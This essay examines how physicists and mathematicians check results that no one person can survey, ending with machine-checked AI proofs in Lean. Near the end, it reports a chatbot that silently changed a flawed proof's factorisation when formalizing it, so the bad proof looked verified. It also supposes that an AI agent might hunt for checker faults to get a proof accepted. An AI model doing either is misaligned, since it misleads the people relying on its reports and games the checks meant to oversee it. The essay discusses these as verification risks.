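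Junk and Lyons use CDF as their example of thorough review. A working group hears each result at least twice and must be satisfied with the answers to its questions. A committee of people who know the topic but did not do the analysis then reviews the draft, and the whole collaboration reads it repeatedly until there is consensus. The process can take years. The W boson mass analysis was also blind, which means a secret offset of up to 50 MeV in either direction was added to the mass.

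A 0.1 per cent error in muon momentum would produce almost exactly this gap, but CDF had tested for that. The Z boson, a relative of the W, can decay into two muons, and earlier experiments had measured its mass very precisely, at 91,187.6 MeV. The same momentum error would have made CDF's value for the Z mass about 91 MeV too high. From its muons, CDF measured 91,192.0 MeV, which is 4.4 MeV above the earlier value and well within the uncertainty.

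This test cannot cover everything, because a W boson decays into one muon and a neutrino that escapes. Physicists have to infer the mass by comparing the muons and the apparent missing momentum with simulations for different possible masses. The result depends partly on how they model W boson production, and Z bosons test that model only indirectly.

In September 2024 CMS announced a W boson mass of 80,360.2 MeV, with an uncertainty of 9.9 MeV. This agrees with the standard model and is below CDF's figure by more than five times their combined uncertainty. CMS had also tested its method on Z bosons by treating one of the two muons as an undetected neutrino, and had recovered the known Z mass. ATLAS's measurement is also close to CMS's. At least one of the CMS and CDF results must be wrong, or its uncertainty much too small, and most of the evidence now counts against CDF. But CMS's measurement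 does not show where CDF may have gone wrong, and CDF's detector has been shut down, so anyone who wants to find out has to work from the experiment's records.

### What caught the errors

A second team helps only if it doesn't share the first team's source of error. OPERA's second run used the same fibre and repeated the mistake, but ICARUS, which didn't use that fibre, did not. Several groups within a collaboration may cross-check a result with their own algorithms, as *Unveiling Hidden Physics at the LHC* (2021) describes, but a miscalibrated detector would distort all their results. According to *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019), the LHC collaborations work mostly independently so that they can verify findings.

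Even separate experiments can make the same mistake. In 2003 four of them reported evidence for a new particle made of five quarks, and six more soon did the same. Larger studies then found no sign of it, and physicists concluded that the particle did not exist. Junk and Lyons suggest that some teams had estimated the background poorly or selected their data without blinding, habits that the independent teams may have shared.

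Some designers of AI systems have tried to copy this kind of independence. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), one automated reviewer sees only the research question and the draft, not the methodology or earlier feedback. This may keep the reviewer from adopting the assumptions of the AI that wrote the draft, but it doesn't keep the two from making the same errors if they run on the same model.

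Tests with known answers are powerful because they can check many parts at once. Planting errors to test reviewers of AI-written work is useful for the same reason. LIGO's test covered the process from the mirrors to the vote, while CDF's Z boson test covered the muons but only part of the reasoning about neutrinos. OPERA had no such test for its complete timing chain because light cannot pass through 730 kilometres of rock. The closest substitute was the comparison with LVD, which exposed the fault.

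Records made this comparison possible years later. They also helped LIGO in 2015, when members wondered whether the new signal was another deliberately injected fake. Every injection leaves traces in the recorded data, so members searched the channels that had been off limits in 2010 and found none. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* still lists the exact time of the 2010 injection for anyone who uses the data.

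Naming the people responsible is most useful before a result comes out. In *Big Dig*, O'Shaughnessy describes co-leading the review of LIGO's claims about the source of the 2010 signal. The job included tracking down possible errors and putting reviewers in touch with people who knew the detector's quirks. OPERA's leaders took responsibility by resigning, but only after others had found the fibre fault.

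A signature on the paper is weaker evidence that somebody checked the result. The philosopher Kent Staley studied how CDF announced signs of the top quark in 1994, when members disagreed about how strong the evidence was and whether colleagues had chosen their selection rules while looking at the data. The group claimed only "evidence" rather than a discovery. Staley argues that the practical need for a statement everyone could sign improved the group's reasoning, because members had to answer the doubters. His argument also fits the cautious title of LIGO's paper. At OPERA, however, members who doubted the result could only remove their names from the paper.

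### Understood, or only calibrated

Under the group requirement, someone must understand why each part of a result holds. Much of a large experiment does not meet that standard, because people can *calibrate* an instrument (measure how it responds and correct for it) without knowing why it responds that way.

No one could explain every burst of noise in LIGO's detectors, for example, so physicists estimated how often noise alone would look like a signal. They paired data from one detector with data the other had recorded at a different time, when no real wave could have reached both, and counted the apparent signals. This gave the figure of once in 7,000 years. In *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog*, the sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years among these physicists, describes their argument over whether to count pairings that contained the suspected signal itself in one detector. Including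 them would treat a possible wave as noise, while excluding them would assume it was real. The physicists understood the method very well, but the evidence didn't settle which choice was right.

OPERA's members had calibrated the fibre without understanding how a bad connection in it would behave. Antonio Ereditato, the spokesperson at the time, told Nautilus that he would have expected a bad connection to give either a signal or none, never a delayed one. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina argues in *Epistemic Cultures* that particle physicists devote much of their effort to learning the limits and faults of their own detectors, and that the resulting knowledge belongs to the experiment more than to any individual. Her first claim describes OPERA's months of checking well, but the second is less help here, because pooling knowledge could not supply a fact about the receiver that no member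 knew.

Calibration is enough as long as conditions stay the same. The figure of 40,996 nanoseconds was presumably right when people measured it, but became wrong when the connection changed. A test on Z bosons supports a measurement of W bosons only if someone understands how the two differ. The lithium trial likewise supports conclusions about other kinds of patients only if someone understands how they differ from those in the trial. A collaboration can therefore rely on calibration alone for many parts, if someone knows what would make each calibration fail and checks whether that has happened.

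That person has to know something about two specialities, such as the receiver and the neutrino analysis. Collins calls the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to practise it *interactional expertise*, and tested his own by answering technical questions alongside a gravitational-wave physicist. Of nine researchers who compared the answers, seven could not tell which was the physicist and two picked Collins. So people can learn enough to question specialists in a neighbouring field, although it is easier to talk like an expert than to notice what the experts have missed.

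LIGO came closest to meeting the whole requirement. It had people in charge of the connections between parts, and once they learned about the sign error, members could work out what the signal should have looked like. OPERA fell short at one connection. CDF and CMS both seem to have met the requirement about as well as collaborations of their size can, with specialists for each part and years of review, yet they published masses that are very unlikely to both be right. For a reader choosing between the two masses, agreement with other experiments matters more than how well either group understood its own work.

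## Proofs too long for one person to check

Mathematicians rely on proofs because they cannot compare a theorem with the readings of a second detector. For most of history, anyone with enough training and patience could check a proof line by line. Philosophers call such a proof *surveyable*. A reader can survey a proof without understanding it, as with the sums of cubes. Over the past fifty years, however, mathematicians have accepted several famous theorems whose proofs no single person has surveyed.

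### Four colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of England's counties and noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether this held for every map. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof, which began by supposing that some maps need five colours and choosing the smallest of them.

Suppose a country on the smallest map that needs five colours has three neighbours. Without that country, the map is smaller, so four colours are enough. The neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a colour for the country when it is put back. Four colours are then enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five, so it cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call a piece of map *reducible* if they can rule it out in this way.

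Every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours, so Kempe only had to deal with such countries. (If three countries meet at each corner, the average number of neighbours in a map of *F* countries is 6 − 12/*F*, which is always below six.) For a country with four neighbours, he only needed to swap two colours along a chain of countries. With five, he could need two swaps, and eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that one swap could spoil the other.

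In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced Kempe's short list with nearly 1,500 larger pieces. They argued by hand that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these pieces. Their method gives each country a score based on its number of neighbours, then moves parts of the scores between countries under 487 fixed rules. The average score stays below six, so some country must end up below that. They chose the rules so that one of the pieces always lies near such a country.

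A computer then showed that every piece was reducible by going through the ways to colour the ring of countries around it. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, gives about 20 million cases for a ring of 14 countries. A person who checked one case per second for eight hours a day would need nearly two years for one piece of that size. A later, shorter version of the proof has 137 pieces of that size, which would take about 260 years to check. Appel and Haken understood why the theorem follows if every such map contains at least one of the pieces and all the pieces are reducible. They also understood why the computer's test shows that a piece is reducible, but nobody had looked at all the cases.

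### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof forced mathematicians to change their idea of what a proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. A proof has three marks. It is convincing, it is surveyable, and it is formalizable, meaning that someone could write it out in a logical language.
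2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because no person could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer, and their trust rests on empirical facts about how such machines behave.
4. So the proof brings experiment into mathematics, along with the possibility of error that experiments carry.

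Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem that people knew from experience (*a posteriori*). Mathematicians had similar worries. Ellen Gethner, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), recalls people asking what would happen if a power surge made the computer miss the one piece that mattered.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In Teller's view, a proof too complex for a colleague to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, whether a good mathematician or a computer produced it, though the colleague has more reason to worry about mistakes. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that calculation has always had an empirical side, since even someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on eyesight and memory. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know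 the theorem only a posteriori, but pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

Detlefsen and Luker's reply is the most useful one for a reviewer. If every check depends on experience, a reviewer can judge a check by how likely it is to miss an error, and a computer may do better than a tired reader. Their reply doesn't make the four-colour proof surveyable, though, and what surveyability requires isn't obvious. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses the term sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler: a proof is *locally* surveyable if people can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if they can grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. People could survey the four-colour proof globally but not locally.

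The four-colour proof is a problem for De Toffoli and Duede, who value proofs because a mathematician can in principle check one alone. If "in principle" allows for a working life of several centuries, the proof meets their standard, but so would a machine-written proof of almost any length. Limiting the time to an ordinary working life would exclude the proof of a theorem that mathematicians have accepted for decades.

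### Who checked the human part?

Appel remembered that at an early talk about the proof, people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty felt the same way about a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

In 1986 Appel and Haken wrote that readers of their proof of the four-color theorem faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. They admitted that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail. In 1998 Thomas, who wrote *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, knew of nobody who had independently verified all of the part meant to be checked by hand. The most thorough attempt was a master's thesis by Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40 per cent of one of the two main parts in a year. Schmidt found an error, which Appel and Haken said did not affect the result.

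Thomas and three colleagues also tried to verify the proof. They soon gave up and wrote their own, which they published in 1997. It has 633 pieces and 32 rules for moving scores. Other people independently verified all of it, including the computer's part, and mathematicians accepted it at once.

Gonthier still saw a weakness, because running the same program again is poor evidence that it is right. The most common cause of "computer" error is a mistake by the programmer, which every run will repeat. (OPERA's second run had the same problem.) In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove formally that part of the 1997 program did what it was supposed to do. He succeeded, but the description of what the program was supposed to do could itself have been wrong. The only way to remove that doubt was to formalize the entire theorem, including the written part of the proof, which took until 2005. A sceptic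 now needs to read the statement of the theorem and trust a general-purpose proof checker, which people have tested on many other proofs.

Gonthier had begun the project mostly to see what the proof checker could do, and was surprised to discover some new mathematics about maps. Having to spell out every step forces people to look for symmetries and short cuts. But neither this work nor the newest computer proof, which six mathematicians posted in March 2026, has produced a simple reason why four colours suffice. The new proof uses 8,202 pieces. It provides a much faster way to colour maps, taking about *n* log *n* steps for *n* countries, where the 1997 proof took about *n*². For a million countries, that means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Quanta Magazine reports that one of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking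 about it. Mathematicians can therefore be certain of the theorem, and learn a lot about how to colour maps, while still lacking the explanation that premise 2 requires.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

Mathematicians had decades to find a better proof of the four-colour theorem, but the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had to judge the one they were given. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the usual greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In 1998 Hales announced a proof, completed with the help of Samuel Ferguson, that reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a few thousand cases and used computers to rule them out. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

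The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees, who ran a seminar on it. They tested many of its claims and found each one correct. After about four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify it completely. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy. The *Annals* published the proof in 2005.

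Spot checks were unlikely to give the referees full certainty. If one of a proof's 5,000 claims is false, referees who check 1,000 at random have only a one in five chance of picking the false one. Spot checks work well for detecting widespread fabrication in a data set, but a single false step can ruin a proof. The referees mainly learned that Hales was careful. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, though it is closer to Hardwig's reasons for trusting a colleague than to having checked the argument.

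Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof and expected it to take about twenty years. A team of about twenty people finished it in August 2014. They formalized a redesigned version of the argument, so their work confirmed Kepler's conjecture but did not certify the manuscript that the referees had read. They used two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, for different parts of the proof. The code in one assumed a result proved in the other, so people had to check that the two versions of that result matched.

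### The enormous theorem

Appel, Haken and Hales needed computers because their proofs had so many cases. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups became too long for one person to check mainly because of the amount of text people wrote. A *group* is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

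The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American (2015) reports that some people put its length closer to 10,000 pages. When Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, it still had a gap. The case of *quasithin* groups, which are small in a certain technical sense, depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages.

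For about twenty years, mathematicians cited a theorem that had no complete proof. Reading the other cases would not have revealed the missing one. To notice it, a person had to know the full list of cases and check that someone had finished each one. Naming people, as the group requirement specifies, would have helped here, since nobody could have answered questions about a finished quasithin proof.

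Even after 2004, few people could find their way around the whole argument, and most of them were at or near retirement. They worried that when they died, nobody would be able to tell whether an apparent gap was real or how to fill it. The original papers would still be in libraries, but they were written in different decades, used different notation, and left out whatever specialists of the time already knew. According to *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015), Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had written a 350-page overview, and a group that included Solomon was partway through rewriting the proof.

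### Twenty-four days in October

AI agents finished the formalization first. In early September 2026, 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing had used AI to formalize four important theorems on the way to the classification, producing nearly a million lines of code in about six months. A team member said that the full classification was still a very long way off. On 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the full classification.

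Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, then directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. An agent that needed a result nobody had formalized yet could assign it to another agent as a new task. The project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

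The agents recorded hundreds of problems in the published proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. There were also 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The Tsinghua team had found that two classic works defined the same term in conflicting ways, which no one reading a single paper could have noticed. The lake team could have defined "mercury" inconsistently in the same way.

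The most serious problem concerned the *unbalanced group theorem*, which helps to show that no simple group is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definitions it needs:

- An *involution* is a transformation *t* that does something, but undoes itself when repeated.
- The *centralizer* of *t* consists of everything in the group that commutes with *t*, meaning that it makes no difference which comes first.
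- *O*(*G*) is the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is, roughly, a part that one can factor out.)
- *G* is *unbalanced* if, for some involution *t*, *O* of the centralizer does not lie inside *O*(*G*).

For example, take the group of all rearrangements of seven cards that can be made with an even number of swaps. Let *t* swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Rotating cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with *t*, and the three rotations, including the one that moves nothing, make up *O* of the centralizer of *t*. The whole group is simple, so its own *O* contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing. The group is unbalanced because the centralizer's *O* is not contained in the group's *O*.

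The theorem classifies all such groups. Axiom began with a proof that John Walter published in 1986, which depended on the claim that applying a certain operation to any group in a particular family gives another group in that family. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents found a counterexample, a group called PSL₂(49), for which the operation gives a group that the family explicitly excludes. Axiom could have switched to a later proof, but would have had to formalize a great many other results. Its staff consulted Lyons and Solomon instead. Mathematicians worked out a new route from ideas that Solomon published in 1976, and the AI system proved the new theorem the route required.

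The classification and Walter's theorem are both true, but a published argument that the original proof depended on had been invalid for forty years. This is more serious than a misprint but much less serious than a missing simple group. The error was easier to repair because two people who had worked on the original proof were still available to help. If the formalization had come twenty years later, Axiom might have had to repair the error without them.

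### Is belief in a proof a social matter?

In the same year as Tymoczko's argument, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave a different account of why people believe theorems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that a proof's formal structure has little to do with it. They describe a proof as a message. A mathematician who thinks they have one tells a colleague. If colleagues find it plausible, it becomes a draft, then a submission, then a published paper. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. On their account, the community regards the theorem as true once it has survived enough of this scrutiny and use.

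Haken's proof began that way. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls that Yale's mathematics department quickly invited Haken to speak and that the room was full.

De Millo and colleagues used this account to attack the formal verification of computer programs. They argued that nobody can really read a long formal verification, let alone discuss it informally with colleagues, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They predicted that such verifications would not affect anyone's confidence in the programs. De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject in a 2026 paper, now that AI systems write proofs.

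Their account explains how people found several of the errors above. Heawood tried to follow Kempe's argument, and the four-colour proof became widely credible after Thomas and colleagues had reworked it. Mathematicians also repaired their own proof of the classification, though slowly.

But the process depends on people wanting to read, and De Millo and colleagues say that mathematicians use simplicity as the first test of whether a proof deserves their attention. Very long proofs fail that test, so they get the fewest careful readers even though they offer the most room for error. Few people read Appel and Haken's papers in detail, and Hales's referees gave up after years of unusual effort. In one example from the 1979 paper, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs. Each group had every reason to find the other's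 mistake, but neither could. A third group then proved the American result another way, which suggested that the American group was right but didn't show where the other proof went wrong. Physicists are in a similar position with CDF's measurement of the W boson's mass.

Using a theorem also does little to test its proof. If the classification had omitted a group, someone who relied on it might eventually have run into a contradiction. But a bad proof of a true theorem causes no contradictions, because everything people deduce from the theorem is still true. Decades of successful use were therefore good evidence for the classification but almost none for Walter's argument. A reviewer can give that record a lot of weight when judging whether a result is right, but has to look at the proof before borrowing a method from it.

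The prediction about formal verification has not held up, at least for mathematics. Flyspeck gave mathematicians the certainty that the referees could not, and Gonthier's proof resolved doubts that reading the program had not. A defender of the prediction could say that these formal proofs were social products too, since people spent years writing, discussing and reusing them. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) take roughly this view in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They consider it beyond dispute that proof is social, but deny that formal verification is opposed to this.

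That defence fits Flyspeck better than it fits Axiom's 43.1 million lines, which hardly anybody will ever read. The social part of Axiom's project was the 15,000 pages that gave the agents a plan and the conversation with Lyons and Solomon. People had also argued about all three theorems for decades before a proof checker accepted them, so they already knew most of the main ideas. The checkers added certainty to results that a community already partly understood, whereas a new proof written by an AI system has no such history.

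## AI proofs checked by machine: what is settled and what people must still read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had made it with Claude and had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in it, and no community had spent decades arguing about its ideas. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note instead of a paper. Alpöge explains in the note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and would have been unreadable. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users share, still certified the proof within a day. They could do this because programs did almost all of the checking and the new theorem's statement was only two lines long.

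### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, it consists of a formal statement, which specifies what the author wants to prove, and a proof, which derives that statement from definitions and earlier results.

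A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement is roughly that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*, then there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof uses *k* = *m* + *n* and the rule of arithmetic that makes 2*m* + 2*n* equal to 2(*m* + *n*). Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that *m* + *n* is a whole number, that the rule applies, and that the last line is the conclusion to be proved. It would reject a proof that used *k* = *m* × *n* instead.

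The kernel checks the steps of a proof in the same way whoever wrote them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a tireless but fallible generator of candidate proofs, and one that nobody needs to trust because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

Lean accepts some statements, called *axioms*, without proof, and most of Mathlib needs only three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. The third allows a proof to treat objects as equal once it has defined them as equivalent, as 13 and 1 are on a 12-hour clock. An author could cheat by adding the theorem itself as a fourth axiom, so Lean can print every axiom that a proof depends on.

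### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained on his blog what people should ask when they hear that Lean has checked a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
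3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in the checker?

A mistake in a formal statement can make it false. Buzzard's example is a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, and whoever wrote it would soon find the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement had accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would have accepted an argument that Fermat knew in the seventeenth century.

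Answering the second question can take a lot of computing. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores. The third question is separate from the first because a large body of code can change what its terms mean. For example, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" might rest on an altered definition that makes it trivial.

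### One day in November

The Riemann hypothesis is about the *zeta function*. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function's value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* and so on. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, except 1. The function is zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This would limit how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

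Mathlib's formal statement follows this description closely. It states that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's general definitions had given it one that nobody chose. Fukui recounts how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false simply because the real part of 1 is not ½. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll calculated that the value is about −0.98, but the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

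People had therefore answered Buzzard's first question before Alpöge's proof existed. The table shows who and what answered each question, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities and Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted Mathlib's definition | None |
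| Does the code compile? | Andrew Sutherland of MIT and dozens of others | Lean |
| Does it prove that statement? | Community members who put Mathlib's statement in a separate file | Comparator and con-leche, which compared that file with Alpöge's theorem |
| Does it exploit a fault? | Sutherland and others who ran the checkers | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers |

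Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error and found that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded its default limit on computing steps, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof and returned no verdict, which Sutherland recorded as a refusal rather than a rejection.

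Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the proof and repeat these checks. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) describes repeating them on AArch64, a different processor design from the one in most desktop computers. People once worried that a power surge could have corrupted the four-colour calculation, and repeating a check on different hardware is a good answer to such concerns.

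*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the same day Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. This put a proof that people could read in doubt the day before the machine-checked proof, which nobody could read, was certified.

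### Could the checkers all be wrong?

Buzzard's fourth question had become urgent that summer. The Collatz conjecture is that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and replacing *N* with 3*N* + 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which was wrong even though both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of a certain kind of definition, so a person could get it to accept a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda did make that check, but the week-old copy that accepted the proof had a different fault, which happened to let through the expression the kernel had not checked. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues released a correction to the kernel an hour after someone reported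 the fault.

De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date, because it took two unrelated faults to let the false proof through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. They may both be right, because the value of independent checkers depends on where a false proof comes from. An honest mistake is very unlikely to match faults in two separately written checkers. A system that searches for anything the checkers will accept could find a proof that does, and an AI agent under pressure to deliver a proof might search this way. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to, but considers the risk serious enough to need a better defence than more checkers.

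Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes, as nearly all mathematicians do, that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a fault. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Both checkers would now have to accept a false proof for it to go undetected.

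Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude's help. One AI system therefore contributed to the proof, to a program that checked it, and to the running of the checks. This overlap would make Claude's own opinion of the proof nearly worthless. But people wrote nanoda and designed Lean's own kernel, and both programs gave the same result on a file that anyone can check again. For these checkers to be wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, they would all need undiscovered faults that happened to let the same 17 million lines pass.

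### When the statement is the hard part

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to certify because Mathlib already contained its statement. Most theorems lack this advantage. To state the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's code needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This reasoning is sound within limits. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the formal theorem would be false and the kernel would have rejected every proof. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

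In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured this reading task for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The statements made up only 0.26 per cent of the Lean code, but they contained 218 custom definitions, often where one could have expected to find a standard definition in Mathlib. A reader had to compare each custom definition with what specialists mean by the term.

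One of the ten was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups and the algebras built from them. Its statement is 223 lines long, with 22 local definitions. Within a day, a critic argued that the groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI replied, and other people found an apparent error in the criticism, but the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could get through the statement in an afternoon. But that reader would have to be a specialist in these algebras who is fluent in Lean and willing to spend days judging another organisation's work. OpenAI's records listed the project as reviewed by an AI agent.

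In May, by contrast, OpenAI had announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in the plane, and on the same day five mathematicians published a short version of the argument that they had understood and checked themselves. Soon nobody disputed the result. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can ever replace such readers entirely. A program could compare a formal statement with an informal question only if the question were first written formally, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful to the original.

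### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, so many that volume also became an obstacle to careful reading. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, according to Buzzard. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented fewer, 162, as machine-verified.

A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release with code, and for around 38 of them (13 per cent), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. A journalist or a hiring committee that saw "comes with Lean code" beside the title could easily conclude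 that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which would have exposed the error if it had covered the affected step. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining Lean proofs would fail his four tests, but in November many of them had not yet undergone all four.

### A sound theorem with an unchecked paper

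A written paper may contain mistakes even when Lean has checked its main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a bad proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which made the bad proof appear to have been verified.

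Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the paper's proof. If an AI system finds an error in that proof, its best option is therefore to prove the statement another way.

Bastounis and his colleagues then compared the paper and the code for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a flow can start smoothly and still break down in finite time. At one point the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on), while the code needs five. At another, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different limits on the effect of pressure. They say that the Lean certificate is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

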